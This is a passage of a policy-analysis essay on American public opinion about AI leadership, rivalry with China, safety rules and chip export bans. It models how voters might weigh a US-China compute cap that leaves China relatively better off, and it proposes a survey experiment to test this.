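Americans sound most competitive in polls that ask whether leadership in AI matters without mentioning what they might have to give up for it. In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults how important it was that the United States "be the world leader in AI development and use". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent answered 10 out of 10 and 72 percent gave at least a 6. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China were the world leader, 38 percent answered 10 and again 72 percent gave at least a 6.

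Leading means being ahead of others, so these answers reflect a preference about relative position, but they don't measure how much people would give up for it. People may also want the United States to lead for reasons unrelated to China. Respondents more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND takes this to mean that many of them want the United States to seize the opportunities of a promising technology, which is a wish for absolute gains.

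The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026 (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34 percent said it was somewhat important. Fifty-six percent of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of people under 30.

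Americans sound less competitive when a survey lets them answer that AI is not a race. For the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,000 people, matched to the population of registered voters, from May 1 to 5. In the detailed results, 50 percent considered winning the AI race with China very or somewhat important, although the summary gives 54 percent. A quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. Pew offered no such answer, which may partly explain why 77 percent of its respondents considered American leadership at least somewhat important. The two surveys also differed in wording and sample.

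Competition with China also looks less urgent than other goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The Associated Press story in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), adds that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half felt the same about competing with China. Respondents could call every goal important, so this was not a trade-off, but the gap suggests that many would put human control first if they had to choose.

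Many Americans don't think the United States leads China in AI. In the Pew survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Another 18 percent considered the two about equal, and 33 percent were unsure. Responses to Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey showed a similar perception. Of those asked about China, 52 percent rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States rated American research that highly.

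These beliefs affect what people think they are giving up. If a pollster asks about stricter rules that might let China take the lead, a respondent who believes China already leads may see little to lose. Another respondent with the same belief may oppose the rules because they think the United States urgently needs to catch up. Polls seldom ask about both the belief and the trade-off, so it is hard to tell which reaction is more common.

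### When leading conflicts with safety

Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might mean giving up the lead to China. Swartz gives neither the exact question nor the percentages, so the majority could be narrow.

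In the same firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, a majority wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if those rules made American companies less competitive globally. Support for keeping the lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that voters would reject rules that put American companies at a disadvantage.

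Apparent support for caution was even stronger in a Fox News poll of registered voters. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Only the second option mentioned China, so respondents could choose the careful approach without accepting that the United States would fall behind. The 80 percent may therefore include people who expected the United States to be careful and still stay ahead.

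In a Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules, and 11 percent were unsure. This is good evidence that Americans will accept slower progress, an absolute loss, for safety. However, Gallup did not make China part of the choice, and people who accept slower progress might still object if China did not slow down too.

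Opinion was more divided in a September 2026 Politico poll of over 2,000 adults. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and possibly falling behind. Many people must therefore have believed the danger was real and still hesitated to slow down. They may have cared about the lead for its own sake, feared what China would do with it, or doubted that an American slowdown would make the world safer if development continued elsewhere.

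In the same Politico poll, 48 percent also thought that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development (Landymore 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). A pause is more drastic than the stricter rules in the Change Research poll, which could be why a majority backed the rules but not the pause, whatever respondents thought about China.

Comparing these polls can't establish whether support for caution falls once people hear that China might benefit, because the pollsters asked different people about different policies. The America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, concluded in 2024 that the threat of China becoming the leader in AI can soften support for restrictions, although rapid development remained a minority position. This is plausible, since naming China also reduced support for trade deals. A simple experiment could test it by giving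 everyone the same proposed rules and telling a random half that China might take the lead as a result.

### American rules alone

Most survey questions about slowing AI development concern American policy and leave respondents to guess what China would do. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted the companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

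Some of the 77 percent who wanted American companies to slow down or stop may have expected Chinese companies to carry on, in which case they were accepting a relative loss. Others may have assumed that everyone would slow down, or not thought about China at all. In the same poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, but we can't tell how many of them expected China to gain from the delay.

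Answers also depend heavily on the alternative offered, as Lieshout argued about governments. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from June 10 to 11, 2026. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety and security standards, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards.

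Advocates could cite the first result as evidence that most voters want to halt frontier AI, or the second as evidence that few do. Both results come from the same survey, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. The policy institute found a smaller shift on local data centres. Support for banning them was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38 percent when it was data centres with guardrails.

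### Keeping chips from China

Americans sound much less accommodating when asked whether to help China develop AI. In its survey, American Compass told respondents that the United States was far ahead of China in AI chips. It said that supporters of selling chips to China argue that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market and that the United States would gain a strategic advantage. It said that opponents argue that the United States should keep "the biggest possible lead over China in our quantity and quality of chips", and that China would never let an American company control its market.

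After answering, respondents considered a compromise of selling only chips that were a year or two behind the best. In the end, 58 percent wanted to ban all sales, 33 percent wanted to sell only the less advanced chips, and 9 percent wanted to sell the most advanced ones. American Compass advocates a complete ban, but it presented arguments for both sides. The result also fits the Chicago Council's finding on high-tech sales to China.

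This is the closest any of these polls comes to a costly choice, since American companies would lose sales if the government banned them. But the question didn't state how much money the companies would lose, and most respondents would not expect to lose any themselves. Anyone who believed the opponents' claim about the Chinese market would also think there was little to give up. So the 58 percent doesn't measure how many people would hold China back at a substantial cost to Americans.

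American Compass asked the 909 respondents who wanted to restrict sales of at least some chips to China which argument they found most convincing. One option was that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead, because anything it sells to China helps China and hurts America. This is close to a pure relative-gains argument, and only 17 or 18 percent chose it, whether they favoured a partial or a complete ban. The most popular argument was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government.

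So most supporters of a ban seem to worry more about what China would do with the chips than about losing a contest, as Powell's theory predicts. But respondents had to pick a single argument from a short list, so someone convinced by both the danger and the race counted toward only one of them. Seventy percent of respondents also thought that the Communist Party controls both private companies and the military, so that helping one can help the other.

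Many Americans who oppose selling chips to China still want an economic deal with it. Before President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, 66 percent of the same respondents wanted Trump to seek a deal that increased economic cooperation, while 12 percent wanted him to take a hard line that further separated the two economies. American Compass classed 39 percent of respondents as strong China hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both its investment in the United States and chip sales to it. Even among these hawks, 55 percent wanted a cooperative deal and 24 percent the hard line.

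### International bodies and treaties

RAND's 2025 survey also asked people whom they would trust with advanced AI (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Respondents first rated how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable systems, and 78 percent gave a score of at least 6 out of 10. The survey then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

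The most common answer was "none of the above", which means many respondents either had no clear preference or trusted nobody on the list. Of those who chose a form of oversight, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, even though the same sample had placed great importance on American leadership.

But people who worried more about China were more likely to choose the US government over a multinational partnership. Controlling for age, income and sex, Sargent and colleagues estimate that the odds of this choice were about 20 percent higher for each additional point of concern about Chinese leadership. By the same estimates, the odds of choosing the partnership instead were about 10 percent higher for each additional point of importance that people attached to monitoring AI.

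These are correlations, so they don't show that making people more afraid of AI would make them more internationalist. A multinational partnership also doesn't have to include China. Respondents may have pictured allies running the systems together, which would leave China no better off. The AI Policy Institute asked more explicitly about coordinating with allies on AI standards and found 55 percent in favour and 26 percent against. Neither result shows whether Americans would accept shared rules with a rival.

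The nearest thing to a poll on an AI arms-control treaty is a University of Maryland survey about a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The researchers gave respondents arguments for and against the ban. Between 60 and 64 percent found each opposing argument convincing, including the argument that American restraint could give an advantage to enemies that used such weapons. Between 74 and 81 percent found each supporting argument convincing. After considering both sides, 74 percent wanted the United States to work towards the treaty and an international agency to enforce it, with no significant difference between the parties.

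At least 60 percent of respondents found the argument about enemies convincing, and 74 percent supported the treaty, so at least 34 percent took the danger of falling behind seriously and supported the treaty anyway. That is encouraging for arms control, but this treaty would ban the same weapons for everyone, and the danger was that some countries might not comply. Under a compute cap, China could gain on the United States even if both countries complied.

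No pollster appears to have asked Americans about a treaty with China that limits compute, or about any AI agreement that explicitly leaves China relatively better off.

### Can the same person give all these answers?

One set of preferences can produce nearly all of these results, even though they look contradictory. Suppose a voter values an American lead in AI, but values the safety she expects from strict rules more. She will tell RAND that leadership matters, and she will also tell Change Research that she prefers strict rules even if China takes the lead. She may also want to ban chip sales, because she thinks a ban would protect the lead and make AI safer without her giving anything up.

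Now suppose she thinks American rules alone would produce only 2 units of safety, because China could still build dangerous systems, but rules binding both countries would produce 5. Because she values the lead at 3, she would refuse to give it up for American rules alone but would give it up for an agreement that also bound China. If many people think this way, polls about the United States slowing down by itself understate support for slowing down together with China.

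Other people could react in the opposite way, supporting strict rules at home but opposing the same rules in a treaty. They may trust the American government to enforce its own rules but expect China to break any agreement, or they may dislike signing anything with China. Pollsters could find out which reaction is more common by asking about identical limits and randomly varying whether they bind only the United States or both countries.

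### Democrats and Republicans

The parties differ more over competition with China than over whether AI needs safety rules.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| Extremely or very important that the US leads in AI (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% |
| Very or somewhat important to win the AI race (American Compass) | 39% | 64% |
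| Prohibit all sales of AI chips to China (American Compass) | 50% | 67% |
| Restrict AI exports to adversaries (AI Policy Institute) | 61% | 72% |
| Coordinate with allies on AI standards (AI Policy Institute) | 55% | 49% |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 88% | 79% |

Pew's figures include people who lean towards each party. The 6-point difference over coordination with allies could easily be due to chance, since the AI Policy Institute's sample included only about 340 Republicans. The differences of 20 points or more over leadership and the speed of development are much too large to be due to chance.

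Most Republicans don't oppose AI regulation even when a survey question sets safety against China's possible lead. Swartz reports that Republicans in the April 2026 survey were more opposed to AI rules than Democrats or independents were, but more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them, including when the question mentioned giving up the lead. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats gave high priority to keeping AI under human control.

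Republicans are more divided about a pause. In the Politico poll, 44 percent of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development, while 40 percent wanted to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. Among Harris voters, 58 percent favoured a pause and 28 percent wanted to continue. A fairly small shift in opinion could turn most Trump voters who have a view against a pause. In Yeung and Quek's trade experiment, news of a larger Chinese gain may have turned the average Republican against the deal, but nobody has tested whether it would have the same effect on support for an AI agreement.

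## What do the studies imply for a compute cap that leaves China relatively better off?

Nobody has tested such a cap, so we can only infer how people with each motive would react to one. In this invented example, the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20, a compute ratio of 5, and the two governments are considering three caps.

| Cap | United States | China | Compute ratio | American cut | Chinese cut |
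|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country halves its compute | 50 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Ceiling of 50 each | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 50% | None |
| Ceiling of 20 each | 20 | 20 | 1 | 80% | None |

The table shows each country's compute on the day the cap takes effect. Under the ceiling of 50, China could later grow from 20 to 50, which would also bring the ratio down to 1.

### How each motive ranks the caps

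The next table shows what each outcome is worth to four Americans, excluding any safety benefit. The first cares only about American compute. The second is a rival with a k of 0.5. The last two are averse to inequity, with the α of 0.8 and β of 0.3 used earlier, but one compares how much compute each country has left and the other compares the percentage each country cuts.

| Motive | No cap | Each halves | Ceiling of 50 | Ceiling of 20 |
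|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Rivalry | 140 | 70 | 65 | 20 |
| Inequity aversion, comparing compute left | 76 | 38 | 41 | 20 |
| Inequity aversion, comparing cuts | 100 | 50 | 10 | −44 |

All four like no cap best and the ceiling of 20 least. This is true even of the person who compares what is left, although only the ceiling of 20 makes the countries equal. Lowering the ceiling from 50 to 20 takes 30 units from America to remove a lead of 30, so she would prefer the lower ceiling only if her β were above 1.

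The rival and the person who compares cuts disagree about the other two caps. America ends up with 50 units under both, so any difference in support must come from how people react to China's result. The rival takes only 5 points off the ceiling of 50, because it lets China keep 10 more units. The person who compares cuts takes off 40, because America halves its compute and China gives up nothing. If most Americans dislike being treated worse than the other side and only a minority think like the rival, as the trade experiments suggest, much of the opposition to this ceiling would come from people who think it unfair.

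Rivals might also disagree among themselves about halving both countries' compute, which keeps the ratio at 5 but shrinks America's lead from 80 units to 40. The ratio may be the better measure if the concern is who develops AI faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, in which the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. With equally capable models and the same share of compute going to research, a ratio of 5 would let America advance about 2.2 times as fast as China. Halving would not change that advantage, while the ceiling of 50 would cut it to about 1.6 times.

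China has the least reason to sign the cap that American rivals dislike least, because that cap would lock in a fivefold disadvantage for China. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a blog post about a proposed US-China agreement, that the concessions most likely to attract China are also the most likely to make a deal fail in Washington.

### Equal limits or a one-sided concession?

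Supporters of the ceiling of 20 could say that both countries would accept the same limit. Opponents could say that the United States would give up four fifths of its compute while China would give up nothing. Both descriptions are accurate, but the fairness experiments predict opposite reactions to them. The first sounds like the equal tariff cuts that respondents thought fairest, and the second sounds like the terms that reduced support for an agreement by 20 points.

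It is hard to know whether people would judge a compute cap by how much each country gives up or by how much each ends up with. Brutger and Rathbun told respondents how much each country would cut its tariffs but not what the starting tariffs were, so respondents couldn't compare the final tariffs. Respondents in their second experiment also thought balanced trade was fairest, so Americans seem to like both equal sacrifices and equal results. A cap can't deliver both if the two countries start with very different amounts of compute.

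Nuclear arms control mostly avoided this problem because the two sides started closer to equal. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, and each had to phase out more than 4,000.

Some Americans may also think their country has earned its larger share of compute, just as respondents found a trade surplus fairer if American workers were more productive. People who credit the lead to American investment and engineering could therefore object to equal ceilings and prefer that each country cut its compute by half.

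Brutger and Rathbun found that people who support international cooperation considered equal terms much fairer than terms that favoured America, while people who identified strongly with the United States saw less of a difference. An appeal to equal limits would probably work better on supporters of cooperation.

Many Americans think China already leads in AI. If they assume China also has more compute, they may see the ceiling of 20 as a concession by China. Telling them the true figures could then reduce their support.

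### Compared with today or with the future?

So far the comparison has been with today's compute, but a cap would replace whatever would have happened without it. Here are two invented futures without a deal:

- China catches up, and the United States has 300 units to China's 150.
- China falls behind, and the United States has 400 units to China's 40.

A cap that held America at 50 units and China at 20 would make the ratio between them 2.5. That would improve America's relative position in the first future, where the ratio would otherwise be 2, and worsen it in the second, where it would otherwise be 10. Two respondents who both care a great deal about the ratio could therefore disagree about the cap because they expect different futures. A respondent who looks at the difference in units instead would see America's lead shrink to 30 in either case, from 150 in the first future or 360 in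 the second.

The real ratio is well above 5. According to the research group Epoch AI, five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent and falling. The ratio is therefore nearly 14, even without counting other American owners. A cap at China's level would cut American compute by about 93 percent.

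The trend up to 2025 looked more like the second future, but American policy could change it. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers, as Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) note in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. They want export rules to aim to keep America's total compute ahead, not just to keep China's chips a generation behind. If the United States is going to sell China large numbers of chips anyway, a cap gives up less of the lead than it seems to.

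### How much safety would make up for the loss?

Nobody in the example wants a cap if we ignore its safety benefit. A cap that makes a catastrophe less likely could be a large absolute gain for both countries. Call this gain S, measured by how much American compute a person would give up to get it, and suppose it is worth the same to each country.

If America gives up a units of compute and China gives up c, America's net gain is V = S − a and China's is W = S − c. The gap between them, W − V, is a − c. The safety gain drops out of the gap because both countries receive it. Grieco's formula then becomes:

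U = S − a − k(a − c)

An American who follows the formula supports the cap if U is above zero, which means S is greater than a + k(a − c). Here a is America's own loss of compute, and k(a − c) is the penalty for losing ground to China.

| Cap | Safety gain needed if k = 0 | If k = 0.5 | If k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each halves | 50 | 70 | 130 |
| Ceiling of 50 | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| Ceiling of 20 | 80 | 120 | 240 |

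For someone with a k of 0.5, two thirds of the gain needed under either ceiling compensates for America's own loss. Someone with a k of 2 needs three times the gain that someone who doesn't care about China's position would need.

We can translate S into a reduction in risk. Gan's illustrative scenario puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if AI development proceeds at full speed and about 40 percent under a strict safety regime. These figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI. A cap with the same effect would lower the risk by 35 percentage points. An American with a k of 0.5 would then accept the ceiling of 20 if avoiding a catastrophe was worth more than 120 / 0.35, or about 343 units. That is less than three and a half times the value of all the compute America has today, and most people would presumably value their country's survival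 more than that.

If she thought the cap would lower the risk by only 1 percentage point, avoiding a catastrophe would have to be worth 12,000 units, or 120 times America's compute. Beliefs about the risk could therefore matter far more than feelings about China. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 increases the safety gain needed by half, while raising the expected risk reduction from 1 point to 35 makes the gain itself 35 times larger.

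But safety depends partly on relative position. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So even an American with a k of zero has a reason to prefer a cap that preserves some of the lead, which would give her country time to respond if China broke the agreement. Good enough inspections might remove her objection to the ceiling of 20, but they would not remove a rival's.

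Gan also finds that an agreement gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts. In his main example, it holds for about 19 months. It holds for about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never works if monitoring costs twice as much. Agreements weaken over time because the countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so a cheater could catch up faster and faster. Capping the number of chips should ease that problem.

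### How much support might a cap lose?

Suppose support for a compute cap on equal terms were 74 percent, the same as for a treaty against autonomous weapons in the University of Maryland survey. With the 20-point penalty from the tariff experiment, support for a cap that left China relatively better off would be 54 percent. If support started at 60 percent, it would fall to 40 percent.

This is not a forecast, because the tariff experiment named no partner and offered no safety benefit, and its penalty includes people's dislike of a bigger American cut as well as of an unequal one. The 10.7-point fall in Yeung and Quek's trade experiment may be a better guide to the difference between halving and the ceiling of 50, because in both comparisons only China's result improves. With that penalty, support for the cap that started at 60 percent would fall to 49 percent. The true penalty could easily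 be smaller or larger than both of these.

The AI polls are somewhat more encouraging, since a majority in the Change Research poll preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The question already mentioned that risk, so 20 points should not be subtracted from the majority. But the poll described only a possible loss of the lead, which is less certain than a treaty that narrows it on a fixed date. Opponents could also publicise the new ratio, which might put people off much as the graph of China overtaking the United States did in the trade experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

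### What an actual proposal would do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades.

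The draft mainly limits training, which it measures in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic:

- It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Developers may not use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Owners must put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility.

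For training, this works like an equal ceiling, except that China would have to cut back too. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times the limit. If the largest American run used 10²⁶ operations, the limit would shrink America's largest run to a hundredth of its size and China's to a quarter. America's largest run would go from 25 times the size of China's to the same size.

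The draft's terms for total compute are much more favorable to the United States. They set no national ceiling, and companies could keep using their chips to run existing models. America would keep its far larger stock of chips and the models it had already trained, at least at first. The US and Chinese governments could later agree to limit how many new chips the world makes each year.

But the draft also presumes that sales of AI chips between members will be approved, which would let China narrow the gap by buying American chips. Americans might be less willing to accept this than the limit on training, since most respondents in the American Compass survey wanted to ban all such sales to China. Monitoring might reassure those who worry about how China would use the chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need both governments' consent.

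The two countries would also have equal power over the agreement despite their unequal compute. They would start as the only members of its governing council, each with a veto. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus, so China could apparently block one on its own territory. Someone who worries about cheating might object to that more than to the compute ratio.

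Scher and colleagues acknowledge that giving up the American lead is a drawback of their plan, but argue that racing would be worse. In the formula, they think S is enormous. Their draft may attract people who agree with them about the risk, whatever k those people have, but it offers little to an American rival who disagrees.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A survey experiment could measure all of this fairly directly. Respondents would read that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20, and then consider agreements with randomly varied terms. The most important step is to vary the cut in American compute separately from the ratio between the two countries' compute. The table shows how much compute China would have under each version of the agreement.

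| American compute under the cap | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 2.5 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 25 |

Within each row, only China's compute changes, so any difference in support is a reaction to China's position. If support fell gradually from left to right, that would point to rivalry. If it stayed level and dropped only in the last column, where America is behind, people would be objecting to falling behind but not to losing a lead.

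Researchers could also estimate k. In Grieco's formula, an extra unit of American compute adds 1 + k to the value of a cap, and an extra unit of Chinese compute subtracts k. If 10 more American units raised support by 3 points and 10 more Chinese units lowered it by 1 point, k / (1 + k) would be 1/3, so k would be 0.5.

Four other features should also vary. One is the safety benefit. Some respondents would read that experts expect the agreement to cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9 percent, others would read that experts expect a cut from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the rest would read nothing about risk. Comparing these groups would show how much the risk must fall to make up for a lower ratio.

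Another is verification, which could range from no inspections to permanent inspectors in data centres. If good inspections made people care less about the ratio, fear of cheating would explain part of their concern. Inspections would not reassure someone who feared what China might do with the compute it was allowed to keep.

The partner should sometimes be China and sometimes a friendlier or unnamed country, to show whether a lower ratio reduces support more when the partner is China. If each person rated one agreement and half of them supported it, researchers would need about 3,100 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two reductions in support, and about 12,500 for a 5-point difference. They would need fewer people if each rated several agreements.

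The last feature is how the same cap is described. Some people would read only the limits, some only the percentage cuts, and some both. The group that reads both is closest to voters in a real debate, who would hear from each side.

Researchers should also ask respondents whether they would prefer each agreement to no agreement, since a choice between two caps can't show whether they would accept either. A random half should first read a projection of both countries' compute without a deal. If the projection changed their answers much, some of the apparent preference about China would reflect guesses about how much compute each country would have without a deal.

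## Where do the findings fail to carry over to an AI agreement?

A trade deal gives both countries something new, while a compute cap makes at least one of them give something up. People usually mind a loss more than they welcome a gain of the same size, so a cap would probably start with less support than a trade deal that did Americans as much good. But letting China come out ahead could reduce support less for a cap than for a trade deal, because some of Rousseau's subjects sought relative gains only when there were gains to divide.

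Many Americans might not consider lost compute a loss. El Baz and Bach (2026), in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*, report that half of Americans see AI as a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next decade. People who hold that view may be glad if American companies have to train smaller models, in which case the trade experiments would overstate their opposition to an agreement.

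### Climate agreements

Climate agreements resemble an AI agreement more closely than trade deals do, because countries accept limits that cost some of them more than others and everybody shares the benefit. In a conjoint experiment reported in 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to choose between global climate agreements. The agreements varied in their cost to households, how countries would divide the cost, how many countries would join and what would happen to countries that missed their targets.

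Respondents preferred agreements that cost less, had more members, and imposed a small penalty for missing targets. They also preferred dividing the cost by a familiar principle of fairness, such as charging countries in proportion to their emissions, to having only rich countries pay. Americans reacted to these features much as Europeans did.

People will accept an unequal burden if there is a recognisable rule behind it. In the three-cap example, America loses more compute than China when each country halves its total, but the same rule applies to both. The ceiling of 20 cuts only American compute, which looks more like a plan in which only rich countries pay. Brutger and Rathbun's tariff experiment gave respondents no reason why one country should cut more than the other, so the 20-point penalty they found may overstate the penalty for an unequal cap with a convincing rule behind it.

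Climate research may also be too reassuring about how the public would react to cheating on an AI agreement. In 2014 Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little support in the United States and 25 other countries for restraining fossil-fuel use only if others did the same. There was more support for economic sanctions and public criticism, especially against a country that was breaking a treaty. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer surveyed Americans and Chinese about the Paris climate agreement, and concluded in 2019 that other countries' failures to cut emissions were unlikely to undermine public support for it.

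The climate results probably overstate how much Chinese cheating Americans would tolerate under a compute cap. American emissions cuts still slow global warming a little even if China misses its climate target. But if China secretly builds a huge data centre, American restraint on compute may not improve safety at all and could leave the United States facing a more capable rival. In an experiment that Schweinberger published in 2022, Americans and Chinese became less supportive of trade with each other after reading that the other country had a poor record of keeping its trade promises. I expect reactions to cheating on compute to be at least that strong.

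### Concessions in a trade war

Most of the trade experiments described a complete policy or agreement, but rivals often take turns making concessions. In April and May 2023, researchers asked 1,913 Americans to imagine that the United States and China were fighting a trade war in 2025 that was costly to both. In the scenario, one country removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods in return, or did nothing. The table shows how many respondents approved of how the United States handled the situation.

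| Tariffs removed in return | United States moves first, China responds | China moves first, United States responds |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 77% | 67% |
| $100 billion | 79% | 72% |
| $50 billion | 63% | 69% |
| None | 60% | 45% |

Approval was 16 percentage points lower when China returned only half of the American concession than when it matched the concession, and was no higher when China returned more. The pattern was the same as in the tariff experiment, but this time the other country was China.

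The results in the right-hand column count against the view that Americans mainly want to beat China. Fewer than half of the respondents approved of the United States doing nothing, even though it would have gained a $100 billion concession without giving anything in return. They liked returning half about as much as returning the full amount. Of the 50 people who disapproved of returning half and gave a clear reason, 32 said it was unequal or unfair.

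In two of the scenarios, the United States removes $50 billion more in tariffs than China. Approval was 16 points lower than for an equal exchange when China fell short, but only 5 points lower when the United States chose to give more than it had received. The two drops differ by about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the contrast could be chance. If it is real, Americans object more to being short-changed than to being generous. A treaty sets both countries' limits at the same time, so the reaction to an unequal cap might depend on whether people think the United States offered the terms or China extracted them.

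Approval in the experiment was probably higher than it would be for a cap on AI compute. The researchers told every respondent that the trade war was hurting both countries, whereas opponents of a cap would deny that the AI race is hurting America. Respondents also judged how their country had handled the situation, and some may have given it credit for trying. That would help explain why 60 percent approved even when China gave nothing back.

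### Opinion of China since 2018

Americans' opinion of China fell after Yeung and Quek's 2018 experiment and has since partly recovered. *Americans views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 27 percent had a favourable view in March 2026, nearly double the share in 2023. This is still well below the 38 percent of spring 2018, though the 2018 and 2026 surveys may not be strictly comparable. *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026) likewise found, in a September 2026 Pew survey, that feelings had warmed since 2021 but remained cold overall.

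Americans have also become more willing to cooperate with China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that 53 percent preferred friendly cooperation and engagement with China in July 2025, up from 40 percent a year earlier, while 44 percent preferred to limit the growth of China's power. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports that by July 2026, 57 percent preferred cooperation and 40 percent preferred limiting China's power. Support for cooperation was even higher in the 2010s.

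A survey of 1,500 adults by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, asked more directly about relative power. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) reports that 62 percent did not expect their lives to get worse if China became more powerful than the United States. Most of that 62 percent expected no change. Only 14 percent of all respondents expected their lives to get much worse. Among people aged 65 and over, 52 percent expected a worse life, compared with 27 percent of people under 30.

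Chivvis and colleagues infer that the public would not want to make major sacrifices to stay ahead of China. They may be right, but they asked about respondents' own lives, not about the country. In the same survey, three quarters of respondents said it was important to them that the United States has power and influence around the world. Someone could expect no change in their own life and still oppose a treaty that let China catch up.

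The warming toward China seems weakest on whether the United States should keep its lead, the question that matters most for a cap. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 58 percent of Americans, and 68 percent of Republicans, called keeping the country's technological edge a very important goal for relations with China. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) describes an autumn 2026 survey in which Republicans were uncomfortable with China equalling American power. Democrats wanted to cooperate on problems such as arms control but were divided over whether they were comfortable with China as a global power alongside the United States.

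Support for dealing with China at all is therefore probably higher than it was in 2023, but it may be lower than in 2018. We won't know whether the penalty for letting China close the gap has changed until someone repeats the experiment.

### Hypothetical answers about an unfamiliar quantity

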